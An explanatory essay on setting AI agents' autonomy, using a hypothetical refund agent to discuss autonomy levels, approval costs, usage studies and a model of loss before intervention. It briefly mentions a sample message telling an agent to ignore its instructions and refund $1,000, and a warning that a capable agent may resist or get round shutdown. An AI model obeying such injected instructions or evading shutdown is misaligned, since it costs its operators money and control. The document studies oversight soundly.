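# How much autonomy to give an AI agent: usefulness against the speed of harm

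## What does it mean to set an agent's level of autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, to take actions over several steps towards a goal. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. An agent that acts without waiting for a person gets more done, but it can also do more damage before anyone stops it. One answer is to let an agent act alone only as far as people, or checks they have set up, can still stop it before the damage becomes serious. Whether this works depends on how fast agents go wrong, how well people watch them, and what "more autonomy" means, which isn't obvious.

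Consider a hypothetical online retailer that hands its refund queue to an agent. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the order, issues or refuses a refund, edits the customer's record and emails the customer. It normally handles 60 refunds an hour, averaging $40 each, for a total of $2,400 an hour. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it depends on exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly.

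### Autonomy, permissions and capability

Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, emphasises finishing tasks independently, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, emphasises a model directing its own steps. In practice, the two descriptions cover much the same systems. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. A program that only sorts complaints into "late" and "damaged" has no such loop, so it is not an agent.

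Each action in the loop is a tool call. The model produces a short structured request (the refund tool, an order number, an amount), and ordinary software runs the request and returns the result. Because the model has no direct access to the payment system, the software can hold a refund for a person's approval, or block it, before running the request.

An agent's autonomy is easy to confuse with its permissions and its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Permissions, which the paper calls "agency", are the systems an agent can reach and what it may do in them. Capability is what the agent is able to do, whether or not anyone lets it do so unsupervised.

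The retailer can change any one of these without changing the others. A small model that recognises late-parcel complaints and little else could run unsupervised all night if all it can do is issue $5 vouchers. A far stronger model, capable of clearing the whole queue, could be required to ask a member of staff before every step. Or the retailer could let the strong model run unsupervised but only allow it to read complaints and write summaries, giving it high capability and autonomy but almost no permissions.

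Employers already treat people this way, as when a new accountant who is able to approve an invoice still needs a signature. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make this comparison and describe two systems that their company, ExxonMobil, deliberately runs one level below what the technology could manage. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this alone, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other systems that use the data. The second helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

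This independence is limited. In the scheme of Zheng and colleagues, an organisation may grant an agent less autonomy than it could handle, but not more. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) also links autonomy to permissions: the less a person is around to correct errors, the narrower the permissions must be for the agent to work reliably. So the retailer can turn each dial separately, but it cannot sensibly set one without considering the other two.

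### Five levels

The idea of grading autonomy comes from work on older machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, this was to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. For example, a machine might gather information by itself and leave the decision to its operator.

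Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user, meaning whoever sets the agent to work. For the refund agent, the user is an employee in the support team, not the customer who complains. Their example is a research assistant writing a report on the economics of AI, but the levels apply reasonably well to refunds.

At level 1 the user is an operator. The employee opens a complaint, decides how to handle it and asks the agent to do parts of the work, such as summarising an order history or drafting an apology. The agent may suggest a refund, but it does not issue one or take any other action unless the employee agrees.

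At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the queue with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the employee edits it. The agent then works through the lost parcels, including refunds, while the employee handles the disputed cases. Each can see the other's progress, and the employee can rewrite the agent's work or take over one of its cases at any time.

At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out most of the work, and asks the employee for knowledge or preferences it lacks, such as whether a scratched lid counts as damage. The employee can pause the agent, ask for changes and have it redo a step, but may not be able to take over a case directly. Redoing a step is also easier with a research report than with a refund that has already reached someone's bank account.

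At level 4 the user is an approver and hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off. The employee can set these conditions beforehand. Suppose refunds above $200 require approval. If the agent handles 60 refunds an hour and they average $40, at least 49 of them must be for $200 or less, and the agent issues those without prior approval. The employee can refuse the few larger ones.

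At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent settles every complaint and works around any obstacle without asking. The employee can read its activity logs but cannot correct or steer it. The only control left is an emergency off-switch, which stops the good refunds along with the bad. Feng and colleagues doubt that such agents are worth their risks in most cases, with exceptions such as a sealed test environment or material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

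The same level number means different things in different scales. At level 2 of the scale by Feng and colleagues, an agent carries out tasks of its own. At level 2 of the ExxonMobil scale, it only gives advice. At level 2 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), it may take a consequential action once a person has approved it. A vendor who describes a product as "level 3" therefore tells a buyer very little without naming the scale.

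### Approval, monitoring and review

The levels describe how much a person takes part. When the person takes part matters just as much, and there are three possibilities.

Under prior approval, a person must agree before an action runs. If the reviewer catches a mistaken refund, the retailer loses no money because none has moved. But each action has to wait for approval, and at the retailer's normal load a reviewer must make a decision every minute while the agent works. Approving a whole plan at once reduces the number of decisions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user can edit and accept the planned steps before any of them runs.

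Under monitoring, the agent proceeds without waiting while a person watches and can interrupt it. Any mistake takes effect and continues until the person notices it and stops the agent. In review after the fact, a supervisor might read a sample of yesterday's refunds, recover what money she can, and change the instructions. The new instructions can prevent similar errors later, but they don't undo the ones already made.

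*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, found that Claude Code users move from approving actions towards monitoring the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. A more serious limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the evidence comes overwhelmingly from programming, where people can test and review the output before releasing it. When an agent pays a refund, there is no such stage for review before the payment takes effect.

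### A level for each kind of action

So far the refund agent has had one level of autonomy at a time. In practice a single level works badly, because some of the agent's actions can do much more harm than others. If the retailer picks a level strict enough for a $900 refund, the agent also needs permission to read a complaint. If the level is loose enough for the agent to read complaints freely, it can also issue $900 refunds without anyone seeing them.

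Developers have mostly moved to finer settings. OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It says actions such as large refunds and order cancellations should trigger human oversight until builders are confident in the agent. In Anthropic's Claude apps, the user can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a choice to make for each class of task. For the refund agent, the settings might look like this.

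| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | A plausible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Read a complaint or an order | No record changes and no money moves | Allow |
| Correct a postal address | Staff can restore the old one if the system keeps it | Allow, review later |
| Issue a $40 refund | A small loss, perhaps recoverable | Allow, with monitoring |
| Issue a $900 refund | A large loss, perhaps recoverable | Prior approval |
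| Email a customer | Nobody can unsend it | Allow standard wording, approve the rest |
| Delete a customer's record | The loss may be permanent | Block |

The middle column describes the action, and approval does not change it. Safin and Balta insist that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action and what it would take to reverse it, not on who authorised it. For example, a manager's approval does not make it possible to recall a sent email.

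Finer settings also have drawbacks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones make the sorting hard to maintain. Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Changing the bank details on an account and then issuing a $40 refund may each look harmless, but together they send the money to the wrong person. The retailer therefore needs some rules about sequences of actions as well as a list of tools.

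### Who sets the level

No single party sets an agent's level of autonomy. The model's developer acts first, through training and general rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for complex tasks. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (money spent, data used) and when the model must pause. It must also include a time after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. For the refund agent, the scope might permit refunds and emails, cap the day's total refunds at $20,000 and expire at 6 p.m.

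The product's defaults come next. Claude Code initially asks the user to approve each action, and users who never open the settings keep that level without choosing it. The deploying organisation, here the retailer, decides which systems the agent can reach and which refunds need approval. Some governments, including Singapore's, have begun to advise organisations on this choice, and Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to certify the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may run. The user can loosen or tighten the settings within these limits.

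When these parties disagree, OpenAI's fundamental rules take priority over the instructions of the business that builds on the model, and the business's instructions take priority over the user's. This ranking matters for refunds because people will try to talk an agent out of its limits. OpenAI's guide for builders includes a sample message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. A model trained to respect the ranking should decline. A $200 limit in the payment software is more reliable because it applies however the model responds to the message.

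Ordinary code therefore sets much of an agent's level of autonomy. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an agent by inspecting that code for impact and oversight, without running the agent. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the user and the agent interact. Anthropic's study supports this objection, describing autonomy in practice as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. Two shops could therefore install the same refund agent with identical settings and supervise it differently.

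The last party is the agent itself, which lowers its own autonomy whenever it stops to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to do this by placing it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. Safin and Balta call such a stop an escalation and contrast it with a checkpoint, a step chosen by the designers where the agent always pauses, however confident it is. Escalation suits cases that nobody could list in advance, such as a complaint in which the customer's account contradicts the courier's. But it works only if the agent detects that something is wrong, and an agent that has misread the refund policy may not detect its mistake. If the retailer already knows that $900 refunds need a second look, it should put a checkpoint there rather than rely on the agent to stop.

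## How much autonomy do agents have now, and what is gained by it?

At every checkpoint, the agent has to wait for an answer, and the person who answers has to stop other work. An agent that needs a decision every five minutes interrupts its supervisor 12 times an hour, which makes it hard for the supervisor to do anything that takes concentration.

### The cost of waiting for approval

Robotics researchers put numbers on this problem long before today's agents existed. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper on controlling several robots at once, proposed a simple equation:

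fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after an instruction. Interaction time is how long a person spends on the robot each time it needs attention. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working. Nobody can drive two cars at once, because a moving car needs steering almost constantly. A factory robot may run for months after a day's setup, so one person can look after many of them.

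Under prior approval, the refund agent is closer to the car. Suppose it works for a minute on each complaint and then waits while an employee spends 20 seconds checking the refund. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so one full-time reviewer can keep three agents working while a fourth waits. Each agent also slows from 60 refunds an hour to 45, because each refund now takes 80 seconds.

Even this figure is optimistic because, as Olsen and Wood point out, interaction time includes working out which robot needs help and remembering what it was doing. Both get harder as robots are added. If the reviewer needs another 10 seconds to take in each new customer's case, the fan-out drops to two. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more accurate model, but the simple division is enough to show the scale of the problem.

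Having the agent ask for approval less often helps far more than reviewing its requests faster. If only refunds above $200 need approval, and three an hour exceed that amount, the agent works for 20 minutes between stops. Even if each of these refunds takes a minute to check, the fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) rises to 20.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the programming agent Claude Code, found that one instruction sets off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A user who is asked to approve every action can face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of these requests, whether or not they have read them closely, so nearly every request delays an action that goes ahead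 anyway.

Running several agents at once leaves a person less time to supervise each one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. At that 3.1 ratio, a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 seconds for each minute of agent work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but with hundreds must choose which ones deserve attention.

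### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how people were handling this trade-off, using two sources of data. The first was Claude Code, which provided whole sessions but covered only one product. The second was a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other businesses use to build their own products on Claude. These calls came from thousands of customers in many industries, but Anthropic could only examine each call separately, so it could not follow an agent through a job.

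Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work.

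Anthropic also measured the move from approval to monitoring. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. The extra interruptions suggest that at least some experienced users were watching, but these users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. Part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people changing the default setting.

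Claude stopped itself more often than users stopped it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The most common reason for these stops was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while only 11% were to get approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

In the API data, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

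Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is best read as an upper limit. But the figure could also miss some involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

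The 0.8% figure needs careful reading because it counts tool calls rather than jobs. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a programming agent may read and edit files dozens of times before doing anything that matters outside the project. By contrast, if the refund agent makes five calls per complaint (read it, look up the order, pay, edit the record, send the email), one call in five, the email, is irreversible, which is 25 times the average in Anthropic's sample. Customer service and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent of that sample, so the average is weak evidence about them.

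Newer data show longer runs and looser supervision. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examined Claude Code use at the analytics firm's clients up to late April 2026. The median turn was still about a minute, but the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. In 83% of these longest turns, people were actively involved for less than a third of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Some of the extra length was idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated testing and release process.

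By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. In August, it changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans so that an automated check, rather than the user, vets each action. Many people who never change the settings now give the agent more autonomy than they would have in February.

In the study of 400,000 sessions, which ran to April 2026, Anthropic estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who knew their subject delegated more, with each instruction leading to about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices. The study excluded sessions with no human involvement, so it probably understates how much autonomy some users give agents.

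### Can agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of its evidence is that the length of the longest turns rose smoothly across model releases. If better models were the whole explanation, it should have jumped with each release. The smooth rise suggests that users were gradually making use of ability the models already had.

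Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things, since METR's is how long the task would take a person and the Claude Code figure is how long the agent ran. The gap between them therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent has unused ability, because an agent might do five hours' worth of human work in 42 minutes.

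The more serious difficulty is the word "handle". An agent with a 50% success rate fails half the time. That is harmless in a test with no real-world consequences, but outside a test the retailer needs to know what the failures look like. Suppose two refund agents each settle 98% of complaints correctly, but one leaves the remaining 2% for staff while the other pays those refunds to the wrong people. At 60 complaints an hour, both fail slightly more than once an hour, yet it would be sensible to consider only the first for running all night. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the claim that agents could work alone for longer, but it doesn't show that their unsupervised errors would be tolerable.

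Some successes also depend on the supervision that greater autonomy would remove. OpenAI found that when its agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in over half of the cases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that unaided completion has since risen. OpenAI's November figures were 35% for tasks of that length, up from 13%, and 46% for tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of AI models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, so it could make sense to give an agent more autonomy in the first job than in the second.

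Olsen and Wood saw a similar gap between ability and practice with their simulated robots, which could run for longer than users let them. Sometimes users didn't trust a robot and gave it shorter goals than necessary. But they also regularly redirected robots that they saw were heading for a dead end. This good supervision looks the same as wasted autonomy when measured from outside. Some of the interruptions in Claude Code are probably good supervision too, since the most common reason for them, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

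The overhang may still be real. If users approve 97% of requests, many of the stops could be removed without changing what the agent does. But the risk of removing them depends on how much harm the remaining 3% would have done, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

### What autonomy adds to output

Greater autonomy coincided with better results among Anthropic's own staff, but it may have been a result of that success rather than its cause. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in their Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better model would produce both changes, because it succeeds more often and gives people fewer reasons to step in. So would staff learning to write clearer instructions. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgments of which tasks were hardest and whether they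 succeeded.

Anthropic later reported that, among its team and enterprise customers, users of its automatic approval mode submit about 25% more pull requests. These are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code. This comparison has a similar weakness, because the users chose the mode themselves and Anthropic doesn't mention adjusting for this. A team with thorough automated tests, for example, may be both more productive and more willing to use the mode.

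In the Jellyfish data, the longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as ordinary turns, but they lasted at least 90 times as long as the typical turn. Output per minute was therefore probably lower, while output per instruction was higher. The longer turns can still be worthwhile because an agent's time usually costs less than a person's. Nuro, a company that Anthropic cites as a customer, leaves research agents running overnight and has its engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

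Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, made a more careful comparison at Microsoft, where they work. They studied engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent, in early January 2026. They used the records of colleagues who used neither to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents. The adopters merged 24% more than estimated (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain showed no clear sign of fading by the end of April. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October and, as expected, found no effect.

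This is better evidence than a simple comparison of users with non-users. These engineers already had AI assistance in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding tools that work more independently. Still, the engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and something else about their work could have changed in January. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure, since splitting one large change into three raises the count without adding anything. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it has an interest in the result.

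One senior engineer in the accompanying survey said that a coding assignment often needed five to ten rounds of clarification, and more to fix errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, but the engineer could use the wait to attend meetings or review other people's work.

Randomised trials deal with self-selection, at least in principle, and their results are less favourable. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a much larger trial, of 4,867 developers at three companies, which found an average improvement of 26%, concentrated among junior staff. However, that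 trial tested coding assistants rather than agents working alone.

METR, which ran the early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, started a second in August 2025 to update the result, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither estimate ruled out no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Others used the main benefit of autonomy, working on something else while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken.

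Asking people directly avoids that problem, but their estimates can be wrong, as Becker and colleagues found. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found median estimated increases of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of respondents' work and 3 times in their speed. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

Hardly any of this research isolates the effect of autonomy. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) came closest. In this controlled study, developers who normally used a copilot, which suggests code or answers questions, tried an agent that writes files and runs code itself. The agent reduced the effort that tasks required and helped with some that participants might not have finished otherwise, but ensuring that users understood what it was doing remained a problem. The two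 tools also differed in more than their autonomy. A cleaner trial would give people the same agent and tasks, randomly vary whether the agent needs approval, and measure the consequences of mistakes as well as the work completed.

Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the broader literature on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting. Agents probably save many programmers time now, but how much of that saving comes from letting them act without approval is still largely a guess.

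The saving from dropping approval is easier to estimate for refunds, and it is small. If a reviewer costs $24 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each case, approval costs 20 cents per refund. One wrongly paid $40 refund costs as much as 200 approvals, so during the day approval saves money if it stops more than one bad refund for every 200 refunds reviewed, leaving aside the customers' wait. At night nobody is on duty, so the retailer must either let the agent pay some refunds without approval or leave 480 customers waiting until morning, assuming eight hours at the normal rate.

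## Why should the speed of harm limit an agent's autonomy?

If the retailer lets its agent pay refunds overnight, a fault that starts at midnight can run until someone arrives at eight. This can be expensive even if the agent isn't malicious or especially unreliable, because everyone who could stop it is asleep.

### Wiener and Samuel

Before AI agents existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people can lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it is. In one of his examples, a car may hit a wall before the driver sees the danger and brakes.

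A person overseeing an agent needs to know when to stop it, as well as have a way to stop it. Wiener compared lacking that knowledge to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because the brain gets no information about where the legs are. He also retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener noted that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

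Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", we must be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want. Another option is to limit an agent's autonomy so that it does not act alone beyond the point where we can still intervene.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, arguing that it has no will and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes a sharper version of the line: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in draft comments after Wiener's death,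 Samuel (1981) described Wiener's fears as largely unjustified.

Samuel's reply reasonably answers some of what Wiener wrote, including his suggestion that machines might come to dominate their owners. But the argument from speed holds even if machines have no will of their own, because it requires only an infrequent malfunction in a very fast machine. Samuel allowed for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning", and in 1981 he credited computers with a million times the speed of the brain.

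### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI agents, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents sometimes make mistakes.
2. Some mistakes do damage that grows until the agent stops.
3. Stopping an agent takes time.
4. Therefore, an agent should have autonomy only as far as the damage it could do in that time is tolerable.

It is easy to underestimate how often a reliable agent will make a mistake. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, that rare errors compound when an agent must get a long sequence of actions right. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 goes wrong. The refund agent makes five calls per complaint and handles 60 complaints an hour, so it makes a mistake about every three hours and 20 minutes. If the errors are independent, an agent on a job of 500 calls would make at least one mistake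 about 39% of the time.

Most of these mistakes don't grow. If the agent misspells one customer's name, the next customer is unaffected. The dangerous mistakes are the ones the agent repeats or builds on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps a wrong piece of information and uses it again, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. If the refund agent saves a mistaken note that all late parcels qualify for a full refund, it may refund every late parcel in full from then on.

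The time needed to stop an agent includes the time someone takes to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and halt the agent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a human reviewer has no real control without adequate information, time to think, and the authority and practical means to step in. A night guard who sees the refund total rising fast on a screen has the evidence, but probably has neither the authority to switch off the payment system nor the knowledge to do it.

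An attempt to halt an agent might also fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or get around a shutdown, and recommends putting the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. If the agent can tamper with its off-switch, stopping it could take any length of time.

There is little evidence on how often people stop harmful systems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) found that a stop occurred in 32% of recorded incidents involving agentic systems, compared with 18% of those involving non-agentic tools. The higher rate for agentic systems doesn't show that limits on autonomy are unnecessary, because a count of stops doesn't measure how much damage came first. About two-thirds of the agentic incidents also involved no stop.

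The conclusion also depends on a more autonomous system being able to do harm for longer before someone stops it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains how this happens with weapons. If a weapon must wait for approval before each attack, its operator can refuse the next one as soon as something looks wrong. If the operator only supervises, the weapon keeps attacking while the operator works out what is happening. If nobody can intervene, it may continue until it runs out of ammunition. In Scharre's account, a person who approves or supervises attacks may not prevent the first failure, but can limit the damage that follows.

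How much loss is tolerable is only partly a technical question. A large retailer might absorb a loss that would close a small one, and a loss that is acceptable once in ten years may not be acceptable every week. The Singapore Consensus leaves deployers to set thresholds for intervention according to their own tolerance for risk. Many seem to use a cruder rule, a limit on the number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such a limit doesn't cap the damage, because ten steps might be ten database searches or ten $900 refunds.

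If the retailer can make a fault less damaging or stop it sooner, it can keep the agent's autonomy as it is, or even raise it, instead of reducing it.

### A simple model of the loss

Scharre calls the damage a system could do before anyone corrects it its "damage potential". This depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the system acts, and how long the correction takes. A simple formula, offered here only as an illustration, turns the same idea into a sum of money:

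lasting loss = harm per minute × time to intervene × share that cannot be recovered

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay 20 wrong refunds a minute at $40 each, or $800 a minute. Staff take 30 minutes to notice, 5 minutes to decide what to do and 1 minute to halt the agent. In those 36 minutes, the agent pays out $28,800. If the retailer recovers only 70% of this, it permanently loses $8,640.

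Now suppose the payment software allows at most 100 refunds an hour, spaced at least 36 seconds apart. Normal demand is 60 an hour, so the cap rarely delays anyone. During the fault, the cap reduces wrong refunds from 720 to 60. The retailer pays out $2,400 and permanently loses $720.

The spacing between refunds matters because, if the software only counted refunds and stopped at 100, the faulty agent could use up the whole hour's allowance in five minutes, at a cost of $4,000.

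| What happens | Wrong refunds | Paid out | Never recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No cap, agent halted after 36 minutes | 720 | $28,800 | $8,640 |
| No cap, staff notice in 15 minutes instead of 30 | 420 | $16,800 | $5,040 |
| Evenly spaced cap, agent halted after 36 minutes | 60 | $2,400 | $720 |
| No cap, agent halted after eight hours | 9,600 | $384,000 | $115,200 |
| Evenly spaced cap, agent halted after eight hours | 800 | $32,000 | $9,600 |

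The overnight figures show why it might make sense to give the same agent less autonomy at night than during the day. The time to intervene rises from 36 minutes to eight hours overnight, and the loss rises with it. Even with the cap, a fault on an unattended night causes a slightly larger loss than an uncapped fault during the day.

An instant off-switch would cut only one minute from the 36, saving $800 in payments, while noticing the fault twice as quickly would save $12,000. Faster detection is therefore probably a better use of the retailer's safety budget than a faster off-switch.

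Scharre's analysis also considers how much ammunition a weapon carries, which limits the damage even if nobody intervenes. A budget limits refunds in the same way. If the agent can pay out only $20,000 a day, the uncapped fault uses up a full day's budget in 25 minutes, before anyone has noticed it. The retailer still permanently loses $6,000, and genuine customers have to wait until the next day for refunds, but the loss no longer depends on how soon someone intervenes.

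### Where the multiplication fails

The formula works only if damage builds up at a steady rate. Some damage spreads instead, with each affected system damaging others. Suppose a faulty agent corrupts one computer system, and the number of corrupted systems doubles every five minutes. After 36 minutes, 2^(36/5), or about 147, systems are corrupted.

When a fault causes harm at a steady rate, halving the time to intervene halves the loss. When the fault keeps doubling, as it does here, halving the time from 36 minutes to 18 reduces the number of affected systems from 147 to about 12. Doubling the time to 72 minutes raises the number to more than 21,000, if there are that many systems left to affect. A delay of only a few minutes can therefore make the damage much worse. Halving the rate of spread helps as much as halving the response time, since a fault that doubles every ten minutes instead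 of every five also reaches about 12 systems in 36 minutes.

The formula also fails when a single action does all the damage at once. If the agent permanently deletes a customer's only record, or emails one customer's medical complaint to the entire mailing list, a person who notices within a second is still too late to stop it. Only a safeguard that comes before the action can help, such as a person's approval, an automated check or software that blocks the action altogether.

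Shavit and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The user notices too late to get a refund. The company that deployed the assistant could have required approval for the purchase, or the airline could have required a human's consent. A faster off-switch would not have helped. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest requiring approval for actions such as large irreversible payments, and say that actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse.

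*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for deciding how much autonomy to give AI in software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". But stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, which takes further work. For example, an agent stopped halfway through arranging a five-person meeting may have invited two people who now expect a meeting that nobody is organising. The Singapore Consensus therefore makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for both stopping the agent and, when necessary, undoing its effects.

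### Is speed the right test?

Some serious harms are slow. Wiener himself described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The owner had time to react but didn't know that he needed to.

An agent could do similar damage through gradual bias. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses two $40 claims a day from customers who write in broken English. This costs those customers about six cents a minute, compared with $800 a minute for the payment fault. But if nobody notices for 180 days, they lose $14,400, which is more than the retailer's lasting loss from the fast fault. The formula still applies, because the time to intervene includes the time it takes to notice. But the off-switch doesn't help, because each refusal looks plausible by itself and nobody has a reason to press it. The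 pattern appears only when someone compares groups of customers over several weeks.

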